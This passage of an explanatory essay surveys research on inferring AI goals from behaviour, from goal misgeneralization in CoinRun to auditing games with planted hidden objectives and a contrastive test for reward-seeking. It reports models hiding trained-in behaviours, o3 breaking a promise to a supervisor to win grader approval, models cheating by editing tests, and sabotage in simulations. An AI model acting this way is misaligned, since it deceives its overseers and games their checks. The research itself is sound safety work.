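They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we take any explanation, reverse the reward function and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, we get the same behaviour from a description of almost the same length. By this standard, "the mouse is good at getting cheese" is no simpler than "the mouse is terrible at avoiding cheese". (Both proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short.)

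All these explanations predict the same moves, so an observer who only wants to predict the present policy doesn't need to know which is right. The difference matters once somebody changes the planner. If engineers made the mouse better at getting what it wants, a mouse that seeks cheese would get more of it, but one that had been trying and failing to avoid cheese would run away from it. The difference also matters for an assistant that tries to give people what they want, since it could pursue something they don't want.

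People attribute goals and mistakes to one another every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they couldn't have learnt from observation alone. One such assumption is that a system that skilfully gets round every obstacle to an outcome isn't trying to avoid that outcome. The experiments below all depend on such assumptions.

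### A known goal and unknown beliefs

Even if a system is rational and we know its goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in new conditions, because we don't know what it believes about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behaviour can reveal.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has learnt exactly how well each works for its current patients, 40% of whom have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for everyone in that group, and treatment B works for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

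Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who already had the new blood pressure. A helps all of them and B helps half, or 40% and 20% of all patients. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% at their new blood pressure. If only B works for them, B helps 80% of patients overall and A helps 40%. If only A works for them, A helps everyone and B helps 20%. Both possibilities fit the AI's data, so its belief about A's advantage (the share of patients A helps minus the share B helps) could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, and we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

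Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are the best anyone can get from behaviour alone. The bounds are more useful when the new conditions are familiar. If 80% of the patients had already been at the new level, and A's success rate across all patients had been 40 percentage points higher than B's, the other 20% could not have reversed the choice. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, we can't rule out any choice based on its past behaviour.

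The uncertainty grows if we aren't sure of the goal. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measurement in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement shows a healthy patient. A's advantage by that standard could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that training can leave a goal undetermined uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

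Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The calculation from *Agents and Devices* can help distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from plain incompetence. In a small maze, a policy that always went to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where lower is better, so it was almost certainly an agent. Another policy, which had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, giving it only a 7% probability of being an agent.

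The CoinRun agent isn't pursuing the coin, but it could be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stayed there or come back. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The agent had learnt by the actor-critic method, and its critic's value estimates suggested a different goal. The estimates were highest next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. Inferring the agent's goal from these estimates would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about where it would go.

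The agent always started on the left, so its goal may have been to move away from its starting point rather than to go right. Starting it at the right-hand end would test this. As with the mouse that may want cheddar or any cheese, a test can distinguish only between goals that somebody has thought of.

Other games produced other substitutes for the intended goal:

- Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learnt to look for the colour more than the shape.
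- They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it had.

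Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such substitutes because the substitutes are easier to recognise or appear more often than the real source of reward. Like the chest agent, GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys it had no use for.

CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could cope with coins anywhere if training had spread them over the rightmost fifth of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learnt to seek the coin after it trained on the original levels and then kept learning on the new ones without any information about rewards.

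These remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin is always at the end of the level. This is easy in a game with one coin. A language model learns from far more varied material, and nobody can list everything that happened to coincide with reward.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

Researchers have tried to identify language models' goals by asking the models to choose between options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented each pair of options in both orders and tested whether a single utility function could account for the choices. It reports that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and treats these preferences as evidence of values that emerge during training.

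The fitting works roughly like inferring the mouse's rationality parameter from its moves. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 80% of trials and B over C in 80%. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1. Under the exponential rule used for MEG, these odds multiply, so the model should choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If it chooses C over A in most trials, no utility function fits all three results.

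Models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites evidence of this, and of judgements that depend on the order of the options, the wording and the way researchers ask for them. It proposes that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent in itself. For example, suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. A single utility function fitted to these choices would give all three options the same value, which wrongly implies that the model is indifferent between them, when it has a definite preference under every ranking.

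*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) looked for similar problems in tests of models' cultural values. It asked models about their values directly and had them judge different versions of a cover letter. The study varied details that shouldn't matter much, such as whether the model compared the letters or rated them separately, and whether it had to give reasons. It concluded that such evaluations are unreliable.

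Even perfectly stable answers wouldn't show that a preference guides what a model does. In the investment simulations, for example, several agents named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks. The answers may also reflect the assistant role the model is playing. Fitted utilities are therefore useful for suggesting goals to test, but they need support from evidence of how the model acts.

### Searching for a planted goal

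A method for finding goals is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer, so researchers can plant a goal in a model and ask investigators to find it. In a 2025 experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then used it in a *blind auditing game*, where the investigators did not know the objective. They also analysed eight auditing techniques.

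The planted objective concerned *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues gave the language model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

Later in 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same game to an AI investigator that could talk to the model, analyse data and use tools for studying the model's internals. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early guesses. When many investigators worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

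We can't tell how well a method works in general by testing it on one planted goal. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked. Their AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to write many different prompts, which suggests that a large part of the problem was finding situations that reveal the behaviour.

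Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours learnt from demonstrations were harder to find than those learnt from documents, and training the model better not to confess made them even harder to find. A success rate on planted goals is therefore weak evidence of how often the same investigators would find a goal that had emerged by itself.

*Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, looked for misbehaviour in models without a planted goal. It put Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage the work, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. In many of these cases, the models were overeager, either taking a role too far or pursuing a goal too hard. Bad behaviour therefore isn't always a sign of a hidden goal, as the security incidents involving Claude also showed.

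### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues developed a test for *reward-seeking*, the goal of doing what a grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. A model may learn this goal during reinforcement learning, when an automatic grader scores its work. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what people want, just as the behaviour of CoinRun agents didn't reveal their goal while the coin was at the end of the level.

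The researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader, which is harder than moving the coin. They could write in the prompt that the grader likes a certain style, but a model may disbelieve this or treat it as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised such a setup as a test and wrote the code it thought it was supposed to write. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described only what various people and graders prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the models couldn't just copy behaviour described in them.

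Their first attempts, which changed only one belief at a time, failed. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, and starts using them. Its goal may be to please the grader. But its goal may instead be to please users, if it has inferred from the grader's rewards that users like comprehensions. In models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

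They therefore gave two copies of each model opposite pairs of beliefs:

| What guides the model | Copy 1: the grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: the grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The users' preference | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Its own habit | The same in both copies | The same in both copies |

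A model can no longer satisfy the preferences of both the grader and the users, so each explanation predicts a different pattern. The measure is how much more often copy 1 uses comprehensions than copy 2 does. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference, negative if it follows the users' preference, and zero if it follows a habit. The test combines Amin and Singh's idea of choosing revealing situations with some control over the beliefs that Bellot and colleagues had to leave unspecified.

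Højmark and colleagues tried the test on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the two copies differed by 81 percentage points when the grader and users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

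They then applied the test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, without its safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

The clearest result came from a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use one editing tool, but could finish its work only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse.

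| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished work | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before the extra training, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finished work. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the work finished. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have been very misleading if the model thought it was being graded on honesty. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

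The researchers also tested two models that had learnt to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader much more than the original did. The average difference between copies was 86 percentage points for the cheating version and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learnt something broader than how to edit tests.

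Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores in almost any training environment. Training also can't correct a model that predicts this accurately, since it scores as well as a model that pursues the goals its developers intended.

Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable than any single score, because one party's documents may be more convincing than another's. A negative result may mean only that the model failed to recall what it had read. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

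The test also cannot show why a model pursues the grader's approval. The model may pursue approval for its own sake, or to keep training from removing some other goal. An experimenter would have to change what approval leads to in order to distinguish these cases, as Kenton and colleagues do when they cut a variable off from its effects. A model that pursued approval only to protect another goal should stop pursuing it once it believed that its training was over.
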